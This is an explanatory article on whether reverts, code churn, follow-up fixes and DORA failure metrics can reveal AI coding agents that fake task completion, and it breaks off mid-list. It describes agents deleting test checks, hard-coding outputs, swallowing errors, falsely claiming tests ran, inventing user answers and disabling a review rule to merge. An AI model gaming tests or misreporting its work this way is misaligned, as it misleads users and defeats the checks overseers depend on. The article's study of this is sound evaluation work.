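# Reverts, Code Churn and Change Failure Rate as Delayed Signals of Gamed AI Agent Work

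## What is a gamed completion, and what is recorded after it?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. Companies that use coding agents usually count closed tasks, passed tests and changes accepted into the product. Sometimes an agent makes a task look finished when it is not, and the count still goes up. Software teams also record what happens to a change afterwards, mostly using measures that predate AI coding. Someone may undo, rewrite or repair the change, or the service may break once it is live. These records could expose work that was wrongly counted as finished, though they arrive late.

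Researchers have mostly either read logs of agents at work to look for false signs of success or measured how often accepted code fails later. Plenty of honest work also fails, so a high failure rate among agents' changes does not show that any agent faked its work.

### From task to production

Suppose an online shop has a bug that refunds the full list price to customers who paid with a discount code. Someone files a bug report, and a developer hands it to a coding agent. The agent edits the refund calculation and runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. It then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes to the shared code that others can review. A server runs the tests again and a reviewer reads the changes. If the tests pass and the reviewer approves, someone merges the PR into the shared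 code. In many teams, merging also closes the bug report automatically. A later deployment carries the new version, often along with other people's changes, to production, the running service that customers use. The new code handles a real customer's discounted refund only after that deployment.

Every step leaves a sign of success. The agent says in its closing message that the job is done, the test server shows a pass, the PR is marked as merged, the bug report as closed and the deployment as successful. Automatic records like these are completion telemetry, and they all exist before any customer has tried the new refund code.

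Managers add up the tasks that agents complete. *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*, from DX, a company that sells measurement tools to software teams, lists the tasks assigned to agents, the share of PRs written with AI help and the "human-equivalent hours" of work that agents complete. DX divides those hours by spending on AI to get an hourly rate for agents. The same framework includes a failure measure, the change fail percentage, but the hours would still include a faked task unless someone later removed it. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merges each month, and that the company responded by reviewing its quality and reliability controls, including its capacity to roll changes back.

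If the refund fix does not work, a developer who notices may merge a revert, which undoes the change, or a follow-up fix, which corrects it. Someone may rewrite the lines for another reason and never learn that they were wrong. Customer service may reopen the bug report. If the refund page crashes, an engineer on call will probably restore the previous version and log an incident. None of this removes the original PR from last month's total of merged changes. A revert is usually a separate PR, so a dashboard that counts all merged PRs together will count the failed fix and its revert as two pieces of finished work, even though the refund bug is still not fixed.

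### Faking the refund fix

A gamed completion is a task that counts as done because the agent produced a sign of success without doing the work that sign is supposed to indicate. An agent could fake a fix for the refund bug in several ways.

- **A weakened test.** One of the shop's tests compares the refund with the price the customer paid, and it fails. The agent deletes the comparison, and the next run passes.
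- **A hard-coded output.** The test uses a single sample order, for which the customer paid 18 euros. The agent adds a line that returns 18 for that order number. Every other customer still gets the wrong amount.
- **A claim of checks that never ran.** The agent changes the calculation and writes in the PR description that all refund tests pass, but it has not run them. The change might even be right. Nobody has checked.

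A completion can be gamed whether or not the agent knew that its sign of success was meaningless. If the agent repairs the refund calculation, runs the unaltered tests and accurately reports that they pass, but the tests don't cover orders with two discount codes, any fault in handling those orders is an ordinary bug and the completion is not gamed, even though the customer gets the same wrong refund as after a gamed completion.

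### Evidence from real sessions

In August 2026 the AI research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which estimates how often agents behave like this in everyday use. Researchers ran an AI judge over 8,600 logged sessions between users and coding agents. They got the idea from posts by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, but sessions from many users give a broader picture than his experience alone. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt cautions that the way he uses agents probably makes such behaviour more common and more visible, since he gives them very difficult tasks with results that are hard to check and often lets them run alone for long stretches.

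The judge looked for two behaviours, overselling success and monitor evasion. An agent oversells success when its messages would give a reasonable user a better picture of the work than its own evidence supports, for example by reporting success after seeing a test fail, or reporting a pass for tests it never ran. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review or editing a test until it passes. Transluce counts a change to a test as evasion if the test can no longer detect the fault. Deleting the failing comparison is therefore evasion, while adding a missing field to the test's sample data is an honest repair.

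Each behaviour had its own rubric, a written set of criteria and worked examples. The researchers drafted the rubrics with one model, Claude Fable, rewrote them by hand and tried them on 100 randomly chosen sessions. Claude Opus 5 was the judge. When it marked a case as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, wrote the best argument that nothing wrong had happened, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to production. A false "verification passed" signal sent to another program counted as having serious consequences only if the log showed that the program then merged, released or deployed something.

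Just over half of the sessions came from a public dataset, SWE-chat. In those, the judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 (roughly 90 sessions each). Including milder cases raises the rates to 34.7% for overselling and 14.7% for evasion, but these figures are less reliable because the second model checked only the severe verdicts. In Transluce's own sessions, the severe rates were only 0.1% for overselling and 0.0% for evasion.

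One of the severe cases would not appear in a count of merged changes. A user had asked an agent to run a planning interview and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer for each one, recorded them as the user's decisions and saved the file to the project. The user objected, and a revert removed the file while it was still on an unmerged side branch.

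In another severe case, the project's rules required an approving review before anyone could merge the agent's PR. The agent turned the requirement off, merged the PR, and turned the requirement back on. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. The tests had passed, so the code may have been good, in which case no later failure would reveal the missing review.

The rates are per session, not per merged change. The *SWE-chat* dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) was built from logs that open-source developers opted in to publishing. These developers are early adopters, and about 69% of their sessions used one agent, Claude Code. In the September 2026 release of almost 18,000 sessions, humans wrote all of the committed code in 25% of sessions, and agents wrote more than 99% of it in 41%. Only 59% of agent-produced code survived into a commit (a saved step in a project's history),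 and a commit may never be merged.

The two behaviours also differ from gamed completion. The judge rated each session by its worst moment, so it counted agents that claimed too much but corrected themselves three messages later, and agents that skipped a check but openly told the user. However, the severe category leaves out agents that sincerely misread a test result, even though a task closed because of that misreading is also a gamed completion. The share of merged changes that agents gamed could therefore be higher or lower than 2%.

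The sample and the judge also limit these findings. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules to break. Many sessions have no review step to evade. The judge read the session log but not the whole codebase, and could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Transluce also found it hard to catch agents that misled by leaving something out. The figures can't be used to rank models, because 3,741 of the sessions judged for overselling ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and only 46 on Opus 4.7, and users give different models different work.

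### The later measures

Transluce's judge could read the agent's own log. The later measures are based on what other people and systems did with the code afterwards, and each is counted differently. Two of them have widely used definitions from DORA (formerly DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software professionals around the world every year. The definitions marked "DORA" in the table follow *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* by Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme. In that definition, a rollback restores the previous version of the software, and a hotfix is an urgent repair.

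| Measure | What counts | Divided by | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Later changes that undo an earlier one | Merged changes | A developer or agent who decides to undo the change |
| Code churn | Recently added lines that someone changes or deletes within a set period, for whatever reason | Lines added | Anyone who edits the code again |
| Follow-up fix rate | Later changes that correct a defect from a particular earlier change | Merged changes | A developer or agent who finds the defect |
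| Reopened bug rate | Bug reports that go from resolved back to active | Resolved bug reports | A user, tester or developer who still sees the bug |
| Change fail rate (DORA) | Deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or hotfix | All deployments | A fault after deployment that forces the team to step in |
| Deployment rework rate (DORA) | Unplanned deployments that result from an incident in production | All deployments | An incident, and a team that deploys in response |
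| Incident count | Disruptions of a running service that the organisation records and responds to | Often nothing; sometimes a period of time or the number of deployments | A monitoring alert or a user's complaint, and someone who logs it |

Churn is the only one of these that can rise without anyone having noticed a fault or decided to undo anything. Change fail rate is measured per deployment, not per change. If a team merges 200 changes in a month and deploys 20 times, one bad change that forces a rollback gives a change fail rate of 5%, though only 0.5% of the changes were bad. Until someone works out which change caused the failure, it can't be attributed to any one of the ten in that deployment.

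DORA counts a deployment as failed only if it causes a problem after reaching production. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) explains in a footnote that a change stopped before then is a success for the process that stopped it. So if a reviewer spots the deleted comparison in the refund test and rejects the PR, the change fail rate is unaffected.

The rework rate is newer than the change fail rate. DORA has measured change failures since its first study in 2014, alongside how fast teams deliver changes and recover from failures. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, recounts that the failure figure did not correlate well enough with the others that year to form a single measure of performance. The researchers came to suspect that it was a proxy for the amount of repair work a team has to do. In 2024 they tested this by adding a question about unplanned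 deployments, and found that the answers about failures and unplanned deployments together made a reliable measure of stability. DORA now has five metrics. Three measure the flow of changes: the time from a commit to production, the frequency of deployments, and the time it takes to recover from a failed one. The change fail rate and the rework rate measure instability.

The survey questions behind the two instability measures do not quite match the short definitions. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from the 2025 study, has respondents estimate what percentage of changes lead to "degraded service", such as an outage, and then need a hotfix, rollback, other fix or patch. For rework, they estimate what percentage of deployments in the past six months were unplanned and made to address a user-visible bug. Harvey's definition of rework refers to an incident instead of a bug. If a shop refunds the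 wrong amount while its servers run normally, users can see the bug, but the team may never declare an incident. An unplanned deployment to correct the refunds would count as rework under the survey question, but under the short definition it would count only if the team treated the error as an incident. If the correction waits for the next scheduled release, it does not count under either.

The answers are also estimates by people who work on the service. A company can instead calculate both rates from its own deployment records, but it still has to decide what counts as degraded service or an incident, and another company may decide differently. Even a carefully kept rate describes a whole application. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses, cautions that the five metrics show what is happening but not why. A rise in the change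 fail rate might come from gamed work, honest mistakes or a deployment process unrelated to agents.

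## Which gamed changes would leave a later trace?

For a later measure to register a gamed change as a failure, five things have to happen. The change must contain a real defect, and someone must use the software in a way that triggers it. Someone must then notice the wrong result, and the team must link it to the change. Finally, the team must respond in a way that the measure counts, such as a revert for the revert rate. The probability of a recorded failure is the product of these steps:

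P(recorded) = P(defect) × P(triggered) × P(noticed) × P(linked) × P(counted)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so P(noticed) is the share of triggered defects, not all defects, that someone notices. Churn and incident counts fit the formula only loosely. Churn can rise because someone rewrote the lines for an unrelated reason. An outage enters the incident count before anyone knows its cause, but it counts against the service rather than a particular change until someone finds the cause.

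### From defect to recorded failure

The shop's refund bug is still there after the hard-coded fix, but it produces a wrong amount only when a customer returns a discounted order. For a customer who paid full price, the list price is the right refund.

*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) describes a model in which a test can detect a fault only if the program runs the faulty code, the fault makes the program's internal state wrong, and the wrong state reaches the output. A later version of the model adds that the test must check the part of the output that is wrong. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) points out that most of the final state could be wrong while the test checks only the parts that are right. In production, customers and staff do the checking instead of tests, and they check even less of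 the output.

In the refund example, a customer who paid 18 euros and gets 25 back is unlikely to complain, so the error might stay hidden until an accountant compares refunds with payments. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) sorts failures in live software by who can detect them. The system reports some, and any user can see a crash. A silent failure produces no sign that a user without special knowledge of the system would recognise. Such faults can survive for a long time in ordinary projects. *Testora* (2025) presents a tool that searches pull requests for unintended changes in behaviour. The tool found 19 bugs that developers had not noticed when they merged the code, and 13 were still in the latest version when the researchers checked.

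Even if the accountant tells the developers and they find the faulty line, they have little reason to revert the change, because undoing a fake fix only brings back the original bug. They will probably write a real fix, which raises the count of follow-up fixes but not the count of reverts.

### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose, with assumed numbers throughout, that a company merges 1,000 changes and that agents gamed 20 of them. Twelve of the 20 contain a defect and the other eight work. Within 90 days, users trigger 60% of the defects, or about seven, and someone notices 70% of those, or about five. Developers trace all five to the right change, then revert one and repair the other four with new changes. The revert count therefore includes one of the 20 gamed changes. In the formula, that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.2, or about 5%.

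A count of follow-up fixes would catch the other four if the team labels those fixes as such. The remaining 15 still count as successes after 90 days: eight because they work, about five because nobody has triggered the defect, and about two because nobody noticed the result. Longer observation and better monitoring could reveal more of the defective ones, but no measure of later failures can reveal the eight that work.

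The number of defective changes is hard to estimate from completion telemetry. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), several models attempted 50 coding tasks five times each. GPT-5 submitted a change in all five attempts at 19 of the tasks, and all 95 of those changes failed. A count of submissions would record them as finished work. The failures were not necessarily gamed, but gamed changes would look the same in the telemetry.

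Using a single set of percentages for all gamed changes is also a simplification, because the probabilities depend on how the agent gamed the task. A hard-coded refund is almost certainly defective, while a change with a deleted test may still work.

### Which measure could catch which kind of gaming

| Kind of gaming | Is there a defect? | Measures that could register it | Measures likely to miss it |
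|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded outputs | Almost always | Follow-up fixes, reopened bugs | Reverts, if undoing the change only restores the old bug; incidents, if nothing crashes |
| Deleted or weakened tests | Only if the code is also wrong | Any of them, if the code is wrong | All of them, if the code is right |
| Swallowed errors | Usually | Follow-up fixes and reopened bugs, once a person sees the missing result | Change fail rate and incidents, if no alarm goes off |
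| Stubs (placeholder code) | Yes, if anything depends on the missing function | Follow-up fixes; change fail rate and incidents, if the stub crashes | Change fail rate and incidents, if the stub returns a plausible value |
| Omitted requirements | Yes, in the form of missing behaviour | Reopened bugs; follow-up fixes, if the team labels the missing part as a fix | Reverts, change fail rate, incidents |
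| False claims of testing over working code | No | None | All of them |

The table leaves out churn and deployment rework. Churn can rise after any of these changes if someone rewrites the lines. Deployment rework rises only if the repair needs an unplanned deployment.

**Swallowed errors.** Suppose the payment provider rejects a refund. The shop's code should stop with an error, but the agent adds lines that catch the error and carry on, so the page shows "refund sent" and the test passes. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which classifies failures in the systems that run language models, calls a failure loud if standard monitoring shows it, for example as a crash or an error code. A failure is silent if the system returns a normal response with the wrong content. The study argues that silent failures are under-represented in issue trackers and reliability metrics because most organisations cannot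 detect them. The agent has turned a loud failure into a silent one, so the shop may learn of the problem only when a customer asks where the money is.

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on language models. In each one, something had failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of them, and the system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none. Five involved swallowed or diluted errors. The study covers one system with one human operator and only failures that someone eventually found, so the typical silent failure may last longer than these did.

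A **stub** is a function that exists but does not do its job. If it stops with a "not implemented" message, the first customer who needs it will see a crash. If it returns a plausible value, such as "email sent", the failure is hidden, as with a swallowed error. A test can also hide a stub by using a mock, a stand-in for another part of the system, because such a test gives little evidence of how the code behaves with the real component. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of coding agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% for other authors. Mocks are a normal testing technique, and the difference does not show that agents use them to fake results.

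*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a plugin, tested it against a mock in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally. The user tried the plugin immediately, and it hung. A fault that shows up this quickly will often be fixed before the merge, in which case no delayed measure will include it.

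**Omitted requirements.** Yang and colleagues collected false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them. Of the 339 claims they classified, 110 overstated how complete the work was. In one session, the user wanted a dropdown list for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, the build passed, and the agent reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still used plain text boxes. A user who finds this would have no reason to revert the part that works, but might reopen the task or file a new request. A new request would not count as a failure under any of the measures.

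Reviewers also stop some of these changes. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by agents on how well the description matched the code. They rated 406 (1.7%) as clear mismatches. Maintainers merged 115 of these (28.3%), compared with 80.0% of the rest. Only those 115 mismatched pull requests could leave a trace after merging. Among the partial and clear mismatches, which the researchers sorted by hand, the most common type was a description of changes that the agent had not made. The score is rough and missed almost half of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample.

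**False claims of testing.** If an agent falsely says it ran the tests but the code happens to work, later measures can't reveal the false claim, and only the log of the agent's session can. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checked such claims separately from the code. It counted an agent's "verified" label as unsupported unless the agent had run a relevant check after its last edit, even if the code later passed the official tests. It found unsupported labels in 22 of 510 complete runs with one version of an agent system and 32 of 510 with another. A single AI reviewer, which could see the overall results, made these judgements.

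### A deleted test can shift the blame

A test checks the current change and stays in the project to check every later one. An agent that deletes a test therefore also removes a way to detect faults in later changes.

Suppose that in January an agent repairs the refund calculation correctly. One test still fails because its expected value is out of date, and the agent deletes the comparison instead of correcting the value. The refunds are right, so no customer complains. In March a developer changes how the shop rounds prices and breaks refunds. The old comparison, with a corrected value, would have failed and stopped the March change before it was merged. Without it, the change reaches customers. The team finds the rounding error, reverts the March change and records it as a failed deployment. The January change is still recorded as a success.

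Deleted tests can distort a comparison of agents' and people's change failure rates. If agents delete tests and people later break the code those tests covered, the failures raise the people's rate.

Evidence from large projects suggests that failing tests can warn of crashes. *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, a study of the Firefox browser, found a median of two crash reports for builds in which every test passed. Builds with at least one failing test had a median of 508 in beta versions and 291 in production versions. This is only an association, but a team could lose that warning if an agent deletes a failing test, which can move the build into the "all passing" group without making it any less likely to crash.

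Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, are an obvious target for deletion. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined builds of the Chromium browser. In three quarters of the builds where tests revealed a real fault, every test that revealed the fault had been flaky in some other build. If an agent had deleted those tests as noise, no remaining test would have revealed the fault.

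New tests do not necessarily make up for lost ones. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, analysed 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained only weak explicit checks or none. Such tests run the code but may pass whatever it returns. Existing tests also miss many of the lines that agents change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that they ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects.

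A change to a test file is weak evidence of gaming on its own. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, mostly because the tasks asked for new tests. A narrower screen found 101 removed lines of checks, but no markers that make the test program skip a test and no cases where the agent's version passed while the project's original tests failed. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of pull requests, in which agents more often added tests alongside their code, while people more often modified or deleted existing ones.

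Agents can also avoid a failing test without changing it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) lists this as a separate way to get an unearned pass, in which the agent knows that the full set of tests fails, so it runs a smaller set. The failing test is still in place, so if the project's server runs every test on each pull request, the failure will show up before anyone merges the change.

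### Hidden tests as a substitute for real use

Researchers can estimate how gamed code would fare in use by hiding some tests from the agent and running them afterwards. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) applied this method to 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests combine those features but add no new requirements. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may use all three in one query. The gap between the two results is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

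Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with code size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size (the paper's abstract gives 28). Size only weakly predicted the gap on any single task. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

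In one run, the agent Codex had to write a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of roughly 2,900 lines. Its submission looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

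Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count this failure as reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose), though they say it was not deliberate. If the agent also reported its results accurately, the failure is an ordinary bug, so the gap between visible and held-out pass rates cannot be used as a rate of gaming.

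More capable models had smaller gaps. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) compares this result with other studies and finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game tasks more or less often. Adding visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

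In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested how well different methods detect gaming. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems and put the test cases and testing script in the same folder as the solution, where the agents could read or change them. They held back about 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. They also checked whether the agents had edited the test files, and asked AI judges to read the submitted code. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

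On the 145 problems with clear requirements, the held-out tests caught every hard-coded solution. But three solutions by Claude Code passed every test, visible and held-out, with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. A few legitimate solutions failed a held-out test because they were too slow or missed a rare case. The best AI judges made no errors on these problems, but there were only 12 gamed or shortcut solutions, and contest problems involve much less code than most real codebases.

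Checking for edited files caught one case that the held-out tests could not. Gemini removed the testing script's time limit, among other changes, but its solution was correct and also passed the original script. In a company, such a solution would work in production, so no later failure would expose the edit to the script. The check also raised false alarms in several runs where Gemini deleted the script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

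A held-out test failure shows that reasonable use of the software can trigger a defect. The lookup-table compiler would fail on the first program a user wrote, so someone would probably notice within minutes. The database might work for weeks until somebody combined a join with grouping. The size of the gap does not predict how soon users will run into a defect, because SpecBench weights every test equally, while real users may need some combinations every day and others never.

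Held-out tests also come with the right answer, which users usually lack. Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that it compiled when it should have rejected them. A programmer who passed three values to a function that takes two would get no error message, and might never find out that the compiler had missed a mistake.

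## What does a revert reveal?

A revert is a more deliberate signal than most because somebody has to decide that the shared code is better off without a change, whereas a held-out test fails automatically. It is still imperfect, because teams often deal with bad changes in other ways and sometimes revert good ones.

### Finding reverts in a project's history

Suppose the shop merges the hard-coded refund fix as pull request 412 and a developer later wants to undo it. The easiest way is to click the revert button on GitHub, the website that hosts the code in many of these studies. GitHub then creates a branch (a separate line of work) whose name starts with "revert-412", followed by the original branch's name. For *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, Gupta (2026) searched for these names, which link each revert to the pull request it undoes. The search misses changes undone without the button.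 It probably also misses many reverts by coding agents, which tend to name their own branches. If teams that rely on agents also use them to undo changes, the search will undercount those teams' reverts.

Another method is to search commit messages. Git, the program that stores the project's history, has a revert command that writes a standard message containing the word "Revert" and the identifier of the commit it undoes. Searching for this message also finds reverts made without the button, unless someone has reworded it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) identified the file that each merged pull request changed most, then looked for revert-style messages among the commits that touched that file in the next 90 days. This method can link a revert to the wrong pull request. If ten pull requests mainly edit the refund file in one month and someone then reverts one of them, the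 search may flag all ten.

As Kraishan acknowledges, a message search also misses silent rewrites, in which someone restores the old code by hand and labels the change as something else. A researcher has to find those by comparing the code with the version from before the original change. Even then, some cases are unclear. If a developer deletes the line that returns 18 euros and repairs the calculation in the same commit, they have undone the fake fix, but the file never returns to its earlier state.

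### Fixing forward and switching off

A revert is quick because nobody has to understand the fault first. An engineer who sees the refund page crash can undo the latest change and investigate afterwards. Reverting becomes harder once other work depends on the change. For example, if three later changes use the new refund function, removing it breaks them. A change to a database's structure can also be difficult to undo after customers have stored new data in it. In these cases the team will probably fix forward, which means leaving the change in place and repairing it with a new change.

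Coding agents may make fixing forward more common, since a developer can ask for another attempt. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reviews a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which found that 69.6% of the fixes that followed an agent's pull request within 30 days came from the same agent.

Teams can also put new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on or off while the software runs. If the shop switches off its new refund page, customers get the old page back within minutes, but the new code stays merged. If the setting is stored outside the code, the project's history may not show the failure. A low revert rate can therefore mean the code is good, or that the team repairs or disables bad code without reverting it.

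### Reverts inside a pull request

Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, looked for reverting commits in 33,580 pull requests by five coding agents. Roughly 890 of the pull requests (2.66%) had at least one. The share ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot.

The undone changes that Oukay and colleagues studied seem not to have been merged yet, although their abstract describes them as unsuitable "after integration". The study analysed 86,315 commits, which is close to the number in the curated part of AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, list 33,596 pull requests in that part and 88,576 linked commits, which are the steps that make up each pull request. AIDev does not include the project's later history, so Kraishan had to collect it separately from GitHub.

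Many of the pull requests were never merged. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied the same part of AIDev and found that maintainers had merged 71.5% of the pull requests. The rate was 82.6% for Codex and 43.0% for Copilot. So most of the reverts that Oukay and colleagues found almost certainly happened inside a pull request, before any merge. Exceptions may include pull requests that an agent opened to undo an earlier merged change, which would also contain a reverting commit and could remove code that a person wrote.

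For example, an agent might add a cache to the refund calculation, then revert that commit after a reviewer objects and before anyone merges the rest. A revert at this stage can still remove gamed work, as it did with the made-up interview answers in Transluce's logs, but that work was never in the count of merged changes. The 2.66% therefore can't be used as the share of merged agent work that later failed.

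The differences between agents may partly reflect how closely people reviewed their work. Kraishan found that Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews each, the most of any agent. Nachuma and Zibran found that the median time to a decision was 13 hours for Copilot and under an hour for Codex. A longer review gives people more chances to ask for something to be undone.

### Reverts after the merge

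Gupta, a co-founder of Greptile, which sells automated code review, compared revert rates across about 918,000 pull requests that Greptile's customers merged between 15 March and 14 April 2026. The number of reverts per 1,000 merged pull requests was 1.19 for Codex, 1.80 for Claude, 2.72 for people, 3.41 for Cursor's background agents and 3.50 for Devin. The rates for Cursor and Devin are based on only about 25 and 39 reverts, respectively.

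Gupta had expected agents to do worse and wondered whether people were giving them the easy work. To check, Gupta compared AI and non-AI pull requests by the same developers, including only developers who had opened at least three of each in April. The AI pull requests were somewhat larger, with a median of 171 lines against 143, though the median number of files was four for both.

| Files changed | Reverts per 1,000, AI | Reverts per 1,000, human |
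|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| 2–3 | 3.02 | 2.99 |
| 4–10 | 2.38 | 2.88 |
| More than 10 | 2.57 | 3.57 |

The agents did slightly worse on single-file changes and better on large ones. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty, since one line in the refund calculation can be riskier than a hundred lines of help text. Gupta also suspects that developers write changes that seem risky by hand, which would make agents look better than they are.

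All four AI rates in the table are well above Claude's overall rate of 1.80, even though Claude wrote most of the AI pull requests in the first comparison. Gupta does not explain why. The two comparisons cover slightly different weeks, and the second includes only developers who work both with and without agents. Some of the agents' advantage in the overall figures may therefore come from who uses them and what they use them for.

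Gupta lists other weaknesses. The analysis assigns each agent pull request to a single agent, though several may have worked on it. The "human" pull requests probably contain a lot of AI-written code too, which would make the groups look more alike. Greptile had reviewed every pull request in the sample, so the rates may not apply to companies without such a tool. Greptile has a commercial interest in the post's closing suggestion that review processes designed for people's code may not suit agents' mistakes, but it has less obvious reason to report that two of the four agents had fewer reverts than people.

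The agents rank in a similar order in Kraishan's results for public projects. Within 90 days of the merge, the search flagged reverts for 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot fell between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to show a difference. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code instead. Its estimate for agents was 1.42 times the human rate, but the confidence interval, from 0.57 to 3.54, was too wide to show whether reverts were more common for agents.

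### Why the rates differ so much

Oukay and colleagues' 2.66% equals 26.6 per 1,000, about ten times the human rate in Gupta's data. The two rates measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that agents' work fails ten times as often. Oukay and colleagues' rate mainly counts reversals made while a pull request was being written or reviewed, whether or not it was merged, while Gupta's counts merged pull requests that someone later undid. The samples also differ. AIDev's curated part covers public projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) up to mid-2025, while Gupta's data come from Greptile's customers in 2026, when the agents were newer.

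Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* that 1.1% of Claude Code's commits were later undone, compared with 1.6% of people's. The rate was also lower for the agent Aider (0.17%, against 0.90% for people), but higher for the agent OpenHands (1.38%, against 1.03%).

| Study | What counts | Divided by | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oukay and colleagues | Pull requests that contain a reverting commit | All agent pull requests, merged or not | 0.7–7.6% | Not included |
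| Gupta | Pull requests named in an automatic revert branch | Merged pull requests | 0.12–0.35% | 0.27% |
| Kraishan | Pull requests whose most-changed file has a revert-style commit within 90 days | Merged pull requests | 6.1–14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits that someone later reverts | Commits | 0.17–1.38% | 0.90–1.6% |

Measured revert rates depend heavily on the method and the sample. In the human column, Kraishan's rate is more than 40 times Gupta's, which is probably too large a gap to be explained by differences in the quality of people's work. Kraishan's search probably counts many reverts of other changes, while Gupta's misses every revert without an automatic branch name.

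Comparisons within one study are safer because the same method applies to every agent and person. Gupta and Kraishan both found fewer reverts for Codex than for people, and more for Devin than for people. But developers choose which agent gets which task, so a difference between agents may come from the tasks, as Kraishan points out.

### Which reasons fit gaming?

Developers reverted code long before coding agents existed. In *Why are Commits Being Reverted?*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016) found that developers reverted between 1% and 5% of commits in two industrial and four open-source projects. They mention integration and build problems as commonly suspected causes. A change can work on its own and still conflict with one a colleague has just merged. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because a revert may also come from refactoring (reorganising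 code without changing what it does) or a redesign. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands' higher rate may reflect its heavy use in new projects, where developers experiment more.

Some companies nevertheless treat reverts as a useful sign of bugs. *Adapting Bug Prediction Models to Predict Reverted Commits at Wayfair* (2020) describes an online furniture retailer's attempt to predict which commits developers would revert. When many commits go live together, such a prediction can help developers find an urgent fault sooner. For this purpose, the prediction does not need to distinguish an honest mistake from a faked result.

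The most detailed reasons for agents' code come from Oukay and colleagues, who examined 500 reverting commits by hand and sorted the causes into eight categories. The four most common were:

- side effects that nobody intended, or code more elaborate than the task needed (22.33%)
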